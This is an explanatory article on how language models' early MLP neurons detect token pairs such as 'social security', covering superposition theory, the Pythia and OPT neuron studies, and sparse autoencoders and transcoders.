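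Google DeepMind's team also tested whether single neurons do the lookup. In the simplest version of this idea, each neuron recognises a full name in one step and writes everything the model knows about that person. Three results count against it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers made the predictions worse, so later layers build on the work of earlier ones.
- The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate overlap was between the years of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance.
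- Many of the neurons that feed the final answer most directly received names that earlier layers had already partly combined.

For the last of these, the team measured how much a neuron's response depends on the combination of names. If $N$ is the neuron's average activation, the measure for "Michael Jordan" is

$$\begin{aligned}
&N(\text{Michael Jordan}) - N(\text{Michael, other surname}) \\
&\quad - N(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + N(\text{neither name})
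\end{aligned}$$

This excess is 1 for a perfect AND and zero for any additive score, for the same reason that addition alone can't recognise two unrelated pairs. In the median case, the neuron's own activation function produced only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already present in the neuron's input.

One neuron in layer 5 did have a clear role. It fired more for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The cosine between its input and output weights was 0.456, so it seems partly to strengthen a "baseball" signal that earlier layers had written. It probably also adds information of its own, because it still separated baseball players from other athletes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, when the researchers removed that signal from its input. On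 Wikipedia text, the same neuron also fired on "External" in "External links".

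## Why would token pairs share neurons, and how many could a layer hold?

Text contains far more distinct token pairs than a language model has neurons. For a probing test, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counted 30.9 million different two-word phrases in a billion tokens of web text. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has one neuron for every 59 of those phrases. Only 11,614 of the phrases occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough counterexamples for the test. A large model could have a neuron for each of these, but most of the others would have to share neurons or have no detector. Sharing causes interference, though less for token pairs than for most features, because only one pair can end at each token.

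### Two kinds of interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways in which features A and B can interfere. In alternating interference, only one is present, and the model may respond as if it were the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model may respond as if the combination were something else, such as an extra-strong A.

Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.3. A later neuron reads A by taking the dot product with A's direction. It can then subtract 0.3, apply a ReLU and divide by 0.7:

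| Present | Dot product | After the threshold | Correct value for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.43 | 1 |

The threshold removes the alternating interference but makes the simultaneous interference slightly worse. Capping the result at 1 would fix the latter, but a single ReLU's output has no upper limit.

Rarer features are also less likely to interfere with each other by occurring at the same token. If two independent features each occur at one token in 100, then out of 10,000 tokens, 198 contain exactly one of them and one contains both. If each occurs at one token in 1,000, then out of a million tokens, about 2,000 contain exactly one and one contains both. The benefit of representing a feature falls in proportion to its frequency, but the chance of both occurring together falls with the square of that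 frequency, so interference matters less relative to the benefit. Gurnee and colleagues use this to explain why small artificial networks put more features into superposition when the features are rarer.

Two different bigrams can never end at the same position, so they cannot clash there. The same is true of trigrams, or of runs of any other fixed length. But runs of different lengths can end at the same token, as "high school" and "public high school" do. Attention can also copy the representation of "social security" to the next position, where it might overlap with that of "security number". Sharing neurons is therefore safest among token pairs at the position where they end.

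Bigrams can also share neurons easily because each is either present or absent. A small value of a continuous feature, such as an object's height, can look just like interference from something else. Gurnee and colleagues note that small networks in earlier experiments rarely fitted more than five continuous features into two dimensions, while an experiment with yes-or-no features fitted many more. The yes-or-no features were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison doesn't show which property made the difference.

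### Two neurons, three pairs

A small example shows how shared neurons can identify a pair. Neuron 1 serves "social security" and "prime factors", and neuron 2 serves "social security" and "blood pressure". Each has a weight of 1 on its four words and a bias of −1:

$$\begin{aligned}
N_1 &= \text{ReLU}(\text{social} + \text{prime} + \text{security} + \text{factors} - 1)\\
N_2 &= \text{ReLU}(\text{social} + \text{blood} + \text{security} + \text{pressure} - 1)
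\end{aligned}$$

"Social", "prime" and "blood" count only as the previous token, and the other three words only as the current one.

| Text ends in | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "prime factors" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "blood pressure" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "social factors" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "prime security" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "social pressure" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "blood security" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
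| "social media" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "national security" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 fires as strongly on the crossed pairs "social factors" and "prime security" as on the pairs it is meant to detect. Neuron 2 has the same problem with "social pressure", which is a common phrase. But a threshold of 1.5 on their sum accepts only "social security" out of all possible bigrams, including those outside the table. Both neurons fire only if the previous token is on both of their lists of previous tokens and the current token is on both of their lists of current tokens. The only shared tokens are "social" and "security", respectively.

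These two neurons can't identify "prime factors", because "social factors" produces the same outputs. Distinguishing them requires a neuron that responds to only one of the two, though it can also respond to something else. If each pair gets a different combination of two neurons, 100 neurons provide 4,950 combinations. As long as no word belongs to more than one pair, the two neurons in a combination fire together only on the right pair.

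Real words belong to many pairs, so the scheme can detect a pair that isn't in the text. Suppose "high school" uses neurons 1 and 2, "public health" uses 1 and 3, and "mental health" uses 2 and 4. The word "health" then feeds all four neurons. In "high health costs", the bigram "high health" activates neurons 1 and 2, which falsely signals "high school". Giving each pair more neurons makes these false detections less likely.

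The neurons' output weights can do the adding, so each pair doesn't need its own later neuron to apply the threshold. If it did, the model would save nothing by sharing the first 100 neurons. Each neuron can write a mixture of the meanings of all the pairs it serves, so at "social security" the right meaning is written twice and each wrong one usually once. With ten neurons per pair, the right meaning could be written ten times.

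### Many features in two dimensions

An appendix to the Pythia study shows how far exclusivity can take this. It describes a way to store any number $n$ of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions and recover them without error. The features sit at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$:

$$w_i = \alpha\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{n}\right)$$

To read feature $j$, a ReLU neuron takes the dot product of the stored vector with $w_j$ and adds a bias $b$. When feature $i$ is present, the dot product is $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi(i-j)/n)$. This is $\alpha^2$ for the correct feature. For its nearest neighbours on the circle, it is $\alpha^2 c$, where $c = \cos(2\pi/n)$, and for all the others it is lower still. The correct feature should give 1 and the neighbours 0, so

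$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2 c + b = 0$$

which gives

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c}}, \qquad b = -\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The radius $\alpha$ is also the norm (length) of each reading neuron's input weights. From $n=5$ upwards, the bias is negative, and both it and the norm grow in size as more features share the plane. Gurnee and colleagues therefore propose the product of the two as a sign of superposition to look for in real models. The correct product is

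$$b\,\alpha = -\frac{c}{(1-c)^{3/2}}$$

The appendix instead prints $c/(c-1)$ for the product, which is the bias alone.

| Features $n$ | $c$ | Weight norm $\alpha$ | Bias $b$ | Product $b\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.309 | 1.20 | −0.447 | −0.538 |
| 8 | 0.707 | 1.85 | −2.41 | −4.46 |
| 20 | 0.951 | 4.52 | −19.4 | −87.8 |

The mistake doesn't affect the direction of the argument, since both expressions become steadily more negative as $n$ grows. The correct one falls faster, roughly with the cube of $n$ instead of the square.

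The construction works only if no two features are present at once. Suppose two of eight features are present, with one absent feature between them on the circle. The two present features still read 1 each. But the absent one gets 2.41 from each of them, so after the bias of −2.41 it reads 2.41, more than twice as much as either present feature.

Precision is another limit. With 20 features, the dot product is 20.4 for the correct feature and 19.4 for its neighbours, so a 5% error is enough to confuse them.

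The circle is also an example of features sharing space in the residual stream, not of features sharing neurons. It compresses 20 features into two dimensions but uses 20 neurons to read them, one per feature. Something else must already have detected the pairs. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the same remedy of large weights and a negative bias to work when there are fewer neurons than features. They also accept that such weights could have other causes. One is pair detection itself, since even a neuron reserved for "social security" needs a negative bias.

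### How many pairs could a layer compute?

If only a few features are present at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, because high-dimensional spaces have room for huge numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. Computing new features from old ones is harder than storing them. Theorists have studied this problem using the logical AND of two inputs, which is the task a bigram detector performs.

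*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how one layer can make the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs readable without a separate neuron for each pair. Each neuron is connected to a random selection of the inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. The reading for a pair is the average activation of all the neurons connected to both of its members. Other inputs can activate some of these neurons, but rarely most of them at once.

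This suits bigrams well. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which gives 100,000 inputs because each token can be the previous one or the current one. Suppose also that a layer has 10,000 neurons that each read a random 5% of those inputs. About 25 neurons then read both "social" and "security". Their average activation is 1 when the text ends in "social security". When it ends in "social media", only the ones that also read "media" fire, so the average is typically about 0.05. For "prime factors", it is about 0.0025. Each neuron would fire on about 6 million of the 2.5 billion possible bigrams, so a researcher looking at a single neuron would see no pattern.

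The example assumes that every input arrives separately. A residual stream with 4,096 entries can't provide 100,000 separate inputs, so the inputs are themselves in superposition. Hänni and colleagues cover both cases. With separate inputs, their construction needs a number of neurons on the order of

$$\frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any reading. With inputs in superposition, it needs about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives a higher figure, $m^{2/3}$, but the theorem in the body has the square root.) Both results assume yes-or-no inputs and a fixed limit on how many are on at once.

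These formulas describe growth for very large $m$ and are of little use for models of realistic size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. That is fewer than the 500 billion possible pairs, but far more than the 16,384 neurons in a layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The formula gives a much larger number than the bigram example because the error has to stay small for every pair, not just a typical one.

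Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit that applies to every scheme. In their version of the task, the network computes a chosen list of $M$ ANDs, and its outputs are also in superposition, ready for the next layer. The same architecture must handle any such list, in any order, with only its weights changing. For a language model, the order roughly corresponds to which meaning goes with which pair.

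The lower bound comes from counting. A list of $M$ items has $M!$ possible orders, and the weights have to specify one of them, which takes about $M\log M$ bits. If a network has $n$ neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, its weights hold a number of bits proportional to $n^2$, so it needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ neurons. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ pairs. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of $\sqrt{M}\log M$ neurons and no errors. The basic version allows up to two inputs to be on at once, which is what a bigram requires.

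The same counting gives a rough upper limit for a real layer. One MLP layer in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has about 134 million input and output weights. If each weight reliably carried one bit for this purpose, the layer could link about 6 million pairs to arbitrary meanings, or nearly 400 per neuron. Two bits per weight would roughly double that. A real layer would presumably link far fewer pairs, since its weights also serve other purposes and training may not find an efficient code.

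The construction by Hänni and colleagues is consistent with this limit, even though it computes the ANDs of all pairs of $m$ inputs, about $m^2/2$ of them, with only about $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. It always computes the same complete set, so the weights don't have to record a choice of pairs. It also leaves the ANDs spread over the neurons, and reading a particular one requires further weights. Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to a whole family of tasks, and that a network built for one task may need fewer neurons. For example, if the meanings of pairs follow patterns, a model has less to record than the bound assumes.

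Words that belong to many pairs cause difficulty here, as they did in the small example. Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that an input affects its "influence", and their construction handles high-influence inputs separately. Their simplest technique works when no input affects more than $M^{1/4}$ outputs, which they think is true of most real cases. With a million pairs, the limit is about 32. Most words might belong to few enough pairs, but "of" or "new" would not.

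### Do trained networks learn to share?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs, and then examined the signs of the weights. Both inputs of an AND tended to have positive weights into the same group of neurons. Each neuron in the group computed a version of $\text{ReLU}(x+y-b)$, and different ANDs used overlapping groups. This pattern, the same as in the two-neuron example, appeared much more often than it would by chance. When the formulas grew too large for the groups to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks didn't seem to have another method.

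Most of these networks had a single hidden layer and none processed language, but they are the closest trained equivalent of a layer of bigram detectors. *Compressed Computation* (2025) used the all-pairs task itself and found densely connected circuits, unlike the sparse random ones that Hänni and colleagues had proposed.

Researchers have disputed a related experiment, in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which seemed to show that each neuron was helping to process more than one input. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a connection around the neurons that, as a side effect, mixed the inputs slightly. This mixing added a small linear component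 to the target, which the network could learn instead. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed that connection and changed how training measured errors. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these groups of neurons identified the inputs, the researchers took the activations that one input produced and moved them to another input's neurons. In every case they tried, the network's strongest output became the one for the second input.

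Whether sharing is better can depend on the exponent applied to the errors. Suppose a network can either handle one input perfectly and make an error of 1 on another, or share and make an error of 0.75 on both. The squared errors total 1 for the first option and 1.125 for the second, so ignoring one input is better. If the errors are raised to the fourth power instead, the totals are 1 and about 0.63, which makes sharing better.

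Language models train on a loss different from both of these, which depends on the probability they gave to the actual next token. The inputs were also a harder case than bigrams because they were continuous and about two were on at once, so interference was common. The failure to share neurons under squared error is therefore weak evidence about token pairs. The experiments do show that whether neurons are worth sharing depends on the training objective as well as on the number of neurons.

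Finding an AND in a network's activations doesn't show that the network learned it. Hänni and colleagues proved that all the pairwise ANDs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer even if its weights are random. A probe could therefore find "social security" in a layer that never learned to detect the phrase.

### When a rare pair isn't worth detecting

A model may do better to leave a rare pair undetected. Detecting it helps only when the pair occurs, but adding its words to a shared neuron can cause errors whenever a crossed pair occurs. Suppose the pair occurs $f$ times in a billion tokens and detecting it lowers the loss by $g$ each time. The new crossed pairs occur $q$ times, and each raises the loss by $h$. Detection is worthwhile only if

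$$f\,g > q\,h$$

The following numbers are purely illustrative. They assume that $g$ is 2, $q$ is 50,000 and $h$ is 0.01.

| Occurrences of the pair per billion tokens | Total benefit | Total cost | Net effect of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 500 | −300 |
| 250 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | +1,500 |

The harm is the same in every row because it depends on how common the crossed pairs are, not on how common the new pair is. "Prime" and "factors" are both ordinary words, so a neuron that reads them will also receive them in many other combinations, causing alternating interference. Spreading the pair over more neurons may lower $h$, and therefore the break-even point of 250 occurrences. If later layers could remove the interference completely, $h$ would be zero and any benefit would justify detection.

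The break-even point also depends on how much of the pair's meaning the separate words convey. In "mental health" they convey most of it, so $g$ is small. In "social security" they don't, so a detector could be worth having even if the pair were much rarer.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a small model that represents only the most frequent features when it has little superposition. With strong superposition, it represents many more features, but they overlap. The paper concludes that large language models have strong superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that this conclusion treats single tokens as the features and relies on measurements of the matrix that produces the output scores. It doesn't show how many rare token pairs the neurons of an early layer detect.

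## How heavily are these neurons shared in real models?

The neurons that detect token pairs in Pythia are shared to some degree, but nobody has measured how many pairs a typical early neuron detects. Gurnee and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence about whole layers: individual neurons predict compounds better than random mixtures of neurons do, the error of sparse probes stops falling at a certain number of neurons, and early layers have unusually large weights and negative biases. The comparison with random mixtures is the strongest evidence, but it shows only that individual neurons are meaningful units. Voita and colleagues, by contrast, describe OPT's early layers as having more neurons than they need. Much of this conflict probably comes from how the two studies selected their neurons.

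### What would show superposition?

Gurnee and colleagues base their argument on two claims. The first is that the model has more features than neurons. The second is that the neuron basis is meaningful, so training would give each feature its own neuron if there were enough neurons, and otherwise represents each feature as a combination of a few neurons. Without the second claim, finding neurons that respond to several features would prove little, because features could lie in directions that don't align with individual neurons even in a layer with enough neurons for all of them.

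They support the first claim with an argument about people's names rather than a count of features. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores facts about more people than that. A full name is at least two tokens, so the model needs a nonlinear operation to detect the combination and add the right information about the person. This argument is reasonable, but it covers all the neurons, not just the early ones, in a much larger model than any they tested. A model also may not need a separate feature for each person, since thirty yes-or-no properties, such as being a politician or being alive, have over a billion combinations. The argument is stronger for expressions like "social security", whose meaning doesn't break down into properties of the two words.

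A neuron that fires on unrelated things isn't enough evidence, even if the model has more features than neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. The neuron can be reserved for A or shared between A and B:

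| Neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, equally likely | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A or B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The shared neuron gives the lower loss, although the model can't distinguish A from B. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

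Token pairs are mutually exclusive, like A, B, C and D, so neuron 111's response to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" could be plain ambiguity. The three "social security" neurons are better evidence of superposition, because their sum separates the phrase from everything else in the text sample.

In the one-neuron example, which option is better depends on how common the features are. If A makes up 70% of cases and the others 10% each, the reserved neuron has a loss of 0.33 and the shared one 0.44. The two losses are equal when A makes up 40%. That threshold doesn't apply to real layers, which have thousands of neurons, but it is plausible that common features are still more likely to be worth a neuron of their own.

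Sharing can also work without combining several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The model already represents which kind of text it is processing, and it can use this to determine which feature made a neuron fire. Similarly, the residual stream at "factors" still contains much of that token's embedding, which a later layer could use to rule out "International Coven" when neuron 111 fires. Many pairs with different last tokens could then share a neuron without the model having to combine it with others.

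### Neurons against random directions

To test whether the neuron basis is meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues compared single neurons with random weighted sums of neurons. They used the compound-word dataset and layers 1 to 4 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, each of which has 8,192 neurons. Multiplying a layer's activations by a random matrix gives 8,192 of these sums, each over all the neurons in the layer. If the features lay in arbitrary directions, the sums should predict compounds about as well as single neurons do.

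The researchers took the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between sequences with and without the compound. They trained a separate probe on each and kept the 50 with the best F1 scores on held-out text. They did the same for the random sums, averaged the results over five random matrices, and found that the neurons scored higher.

We would expect this result if a small number of neurons detect each compound. Suppose one neuron's activation rises by 1 at "social security", while the other 8,191 vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a random sum with weights of typical size 1, the others add noise with a standard deviation of about 9, which hides the signal. A random sum can detect the compound well only if many neurons carry some information about it.

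Gurnee and colleagues think the test understates the advantage of neurons, because the negative examples were easy and clues from the surrounding text probably helped the random sums.

The test supports the claim that neurons matter, but it doesn't measure how heavily they are shared. A layer with a reserved neuron for every compound would pass too, probably by a wider margin. Random directions are also a weak baseline, so some carefully chosen set of directions might still predict compounds better than neurons do.

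### The bend in the probe's error

The smallest number of neurons that classifies a compound correctly may underestimate how many the model uses for it. Suppose the activations of three neurons always sum to more than 5.1 at "social security" and less than 4.9 elsewhere. A probe with a cut-off of 5 would have a perfect F1 of 1, but the gap of 0.2 leaves a later layer little room for error. Adding more neurons could widen the gap, but it couldn't raise F1 any further.

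Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured the probes' logistic loss, which keeps falling as a correct classification becomes more confident. They measured it on held-out text for a range of k, again in layers 1 to 4 of the 1-billion-parameter model. The loss followed a power law as k grew, falling by about the same percentage with each doubling of k, until it reached a bend after which extra neurons brought no improvement. They suggest that the bend may indicate the "true" number of neurons that implement the feature.

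The bend also appeared when the probes used random sums, which is a serious problem for that interpretation. A random basis has no small set of "true" neurons to find, so something else must be able to cause a bend. The existence of a bend is therefore not informative by itself, though it could be if the bend came at a much smaller k for neurons than for random sums.

One possible cause of the bend is the amount of data. The dataset has about 8,000 sequences per compound, of which about 1,600 contain the compound. Each added input gives the probe another weight to estimate from the same examples, and eventually the estimation error cancels out any new information. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with ten times as many sequences. If the bend moved to a larger k, it would reflect the dataset and not the model.

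Even if the bend stayed in place, it would only measure how many neurons carry useful information, which may differ from how many the model relies on. For example, the probe might include neurons that respond to the topic of the text rather than the phrase. The probes usually had lower loss with neurons than with random sums. This part of the result is more reliable, and it agrees with the F1 comparison.

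### Large weights and negative biases

The claim that early layers use the most superposition is based mainly on their weights. In the circle construction, packing more features into two dimensions requires larger input weights and a more negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied each neuron's bias by the norm of its input weights in all seven Pythia models. The products were much more negative in the early layers. From this and the results for small artificial networks, they concluded that the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

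The circle construction doesn't model shared neurons, so its link to them is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues think more crowding in the residual stream may go along with more crowding among neurons, but they didn't show this. They also note that some forms of superposition might leave the weights looking ordinary.

The product is an unreliable measure of sharing, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each word has a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the vectors of all other words, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on each of its words and a bias of −1.

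| Neuron | Weight norm | Bias | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for one pair | 1.41 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Shared by ten pairs with no words in common | 4.47 | −1 | −4.47 |
| Reserved for one pair, all input weights and bias doubled | 2.83 | −2 | −5.66 |

Sharing makes the product more negative, as expected from the argument, but doubling the reserved neuron's input weights and bias lowers it even more without changing what the neuron detects. With ReLU, halving the output weights would exactly cancel the doubling, and with Pythia's GELU it would nearly do so. Dividing the bias by the norm avoids this problem, but sharing makes that ratio less negative, from −0.71 for one pair to −0.22 for ten.

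Rare firing can also explain a large negative bias. A neuron that responds only to one uncommon word needs a high threshold to exclude everything else, whether or not other features share the neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found large negative biases among GPT-2's universal neurons, many of which respond to a single token or letter. So in GPT-2, large negative biases also occur in neurons that look unusually specific.

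The pattern also isn't specific to token pairs. The smallest Pythia model has six layers, so the first quarter is one and a half layers. Pythia's first MLP layer receives no information about the previous token, so detecting token pairs can't explain any large negative biases there.

### Two opposite accounts of early layers

Voita and colleagues describe nearly the reverse layout. They think early layers have far fewer concepts per neuron than later ones, so a model can reserve some early neurons for particular patterns. OPT's many dead neurons fit this account well.

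| | Gurnee and colleagues | Voita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | OPT, 125 million to 66 billion parameters |
| Activation function | GELU | ReLU |
| Neurons examined most closely | Those that best predict one of 21 compounds | Those with one to five tokens behind 95% of their firings |
| Early layers | Most crowded, with neurons shared by many n-grams | Neurons to spare, some reserved for single tokens |
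| Later layers | Apparently reserved neurons for contexts such as French, mostly in the middle | Concepts spread over many neurons |

The findings on later layers are easier to reconcile. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to particular natural languages, programming languages and sources of text, nine of each. These are broad, common features, and a model could have a dedicated neuron for each while representing thousands of finer distinctions across the other neurons. Voita and colleagues also acknowledge that higher layers can contain a few specialised neurons.

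The early layers are harder to judge because the two groups make different assumptions about how many features there are to represent, and each can be right about its own kind of feature. Voita and colleagues consider the number of shallow patterns small, which is true of single tokens but not of pairs. Gurnee and colleagues assume that the model needs a "pseudo-vocabulary" that could include all common n-grams.

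### What could explain the difference?

The activation function may help explain the dead neurons, because a ReLU neuron can get stuck at zero during training, but it doesn't explain the specialised neurons very well. OPT's 350-million-parameter model uses ReLU but has neither dead neurons nor neurons with few triggers. GPT-2 uses GELU and has many neurons that each respond to a single word or fragment.

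Model size probably explains part of the difference. All of the Pythia models are smaller than the largest OPT models, which were the only ones in OPT with a substantial proportion of neurons with one to five main triggers, although smaller OPT models had some token detectors. Within Pythia, the largest model represented compounds about as sparsely as the smallest, so nothing suggests that its neurons become more specialised with size as OPT's do. However, that comparison covers compounds, and OPT's trend is clearest for single tokens.

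The difference between tokens and pairs seems more important. Gurnee and colleagues also probed Pythia for whether a token has a particular prefix or suffix. Probes that used the whole layer did fairly well, but no small set of neurons was enough. The researchers suggest that a model is unlikely to reserve neurons for properties of single tokens, because the token embedding already contains them. This reasoning doesn't hold in general, since OPT has thousands of neurons that each recognise forms of one word. A suffix such as "-ing" also belongs to hundreds of tokens, so Pythia could lack a suffix neuron and still have a neuron for "weather".

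If Pythia does have such neurons, many of them might be in its first MLP layer, which the search for compound-word neurons left out.

The selection methods matter at least as much, because each discards the kind of neuron that the other study reports. One of OPT's token detectors responds to "school" in all its forms. A similar neuron in Pythia would fire on "high school", one of the 21 compounds, but also on "law school" and every other pair ending in "school". Its F1 score would be about 0.5, so probing would select neurons that respond only to the full compound rather than this one. Conversely, the filter used on OPT would exclude neuron 111 because it fires on far too many different tokens.

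The Pythia results include seven neurons chosen without regard to what they detect (neuron 0 of layer 1 in each model), and all seven fired on a mixture of n-grams. If 35% of the neurons in that layer were each reserved for one feature, seven arbitrary picks would all be mixed about 5% of the time. This small sample therefore makes it unlikely that most of the layer's neurons are reserved for single features, but a sizeable minority could be.

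OPT's filter also allows some sharing within the neurons it accepts. Up to 5% of a token detector's firings can be on other tokens, so a detector that fires 1,000 times in the sample could also be firing on 50 different rare n-grams. Gurnee and colleagues expected something like this, noting that even an important, common feature may share its neuron with rare features that seldom occur alongside it. Such a neuron is in practice dedicated to the common feature, since its firing almost always indicates that feature, but it still takes part in superposition.

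Dead neurons are the strongest reason to doubt that early layers are crowded, because a layer with far more pairs to represent than neurons would be expected to use most of them. But neurons that got stuck at zero early in training can't easily become active again, so their being dead doesn't show that the layer didn't need them. A layer of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model with 70% dead neurons has about 11,000 live ones, fewer than the 16,384 neurons in a layer of the largest Pythia model, and those live neurons could be just as crowded. If the silent neurons instead detect very rare strings, that would favour the account by Voita and colleagues.

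The evidence therefore fits a layer in which a minority of neurons are reserved for common tokens and a larger number are shared by many pairs, but it doesn't establish the proportions. It also doesn't show that neurons are shared more heavily in early layers than in later ones, because that comparison relies on the weight pattern, which has too many other possible causes.

### An experiment that could settle it

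A good test would apply one procedure to both kinds of model. Researchers could start with the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which both have 32 layers of 16,384 neurons. They would pick 1,000 live neurons at random from each early layer and record every firing, strong or weak, on the same billion or more tokens. To separate pair detectors from token detectors, they would replace the previous token for each common trigger and see whether the neuron stops firing. A sample of 1,000 would give the share of reserved neurons to within about 3 percentage points.

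If most live neurons in both models have many unrelated triggers, the choice of neurons would explain most of the conflict. If OPT's neurons are much more specialised than the other model's, the next step would be to train two small models that differ only in their activation function.

Finding mixed neurons would still not prove superposition. Researchers would have to show that one layer distinguishes more pairs than it has neurons, and that it tells each pair apart from its own crossed pairs. They would need to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the model, because a probe can read many pairs even from a layer with random weights. They would also have to switch off the neurons for a sample of pairs and check that the model's predictions after those pairs get worse.

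### Dictionaries of learned features

Sparse autoencoders avoid choosing between neurons and random directions by learning the directions from the activations. They approximate a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction of length 1, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed vector. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at a time. The list of directions, called a dictionary, can be much longer than the number of neurons.

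In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to a model with a single transformer layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argued that most of its features were interpretable and that several had specific effects that no single neuron had.

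This supports the idea that features can be combinations of neurons, but it doesn't show that the layer has eight features per neuron, because the researchers chose the dictionary's size. They also trained a dictionary with 256 features per neuron on the same layer. Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several more specific ones, so the number of features depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides the data.

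*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that learned features scored higher than neurons, on average, on automatic measures of interpretability. Learned features are therefore a stronger comparison for neurons than the random directions used in the earlier test. But the average covers all features, so it doesn't show how neurons and learned features compare on token pairs.

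A forum post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, comes closer to the compound-word neurons because it covers layer 2 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, one layer after neuron 111. The author reports over 600 features with a single meaning and expects that 8,000 to 16,000 could be found. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so the reported number is less than one feature per neuron and doesn't demonstrate superposition. The expected total, four to eight features per neuron, would demonstrate it but is unconfirmed.

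Sparse autoencoders often learn features that do little more than reconstruct the current token, because common tokens appear so often in the training data. A feature for "security" may therefore reflect the token's embedding passing through the layer, so it doesn't show that the layer's neurons helped detect the word. A feature for "social security" would be more informative, since representing it requires information from two positions.

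Bricken and colleagues also worried that some methods of learning a dictionary might be powerful enough to recover features that the model itself can't use. They chose sparse autoencoders partly because these resemble an MLP layer and so should have similar limits.

### Features that replace the MLP layers

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features imitate the layer's computation instead of describing its activations, as a sparse autoencoder's features do. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP layer and all later ones. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how active features influenced each other and the model's next token on a particular prompt.

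They trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features in total for an 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only around a hundred features were active at each token position. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph contained features for the individual words, and these promoted features for writing each word's first letter in the right place. So the method finds separate features for different whole words.

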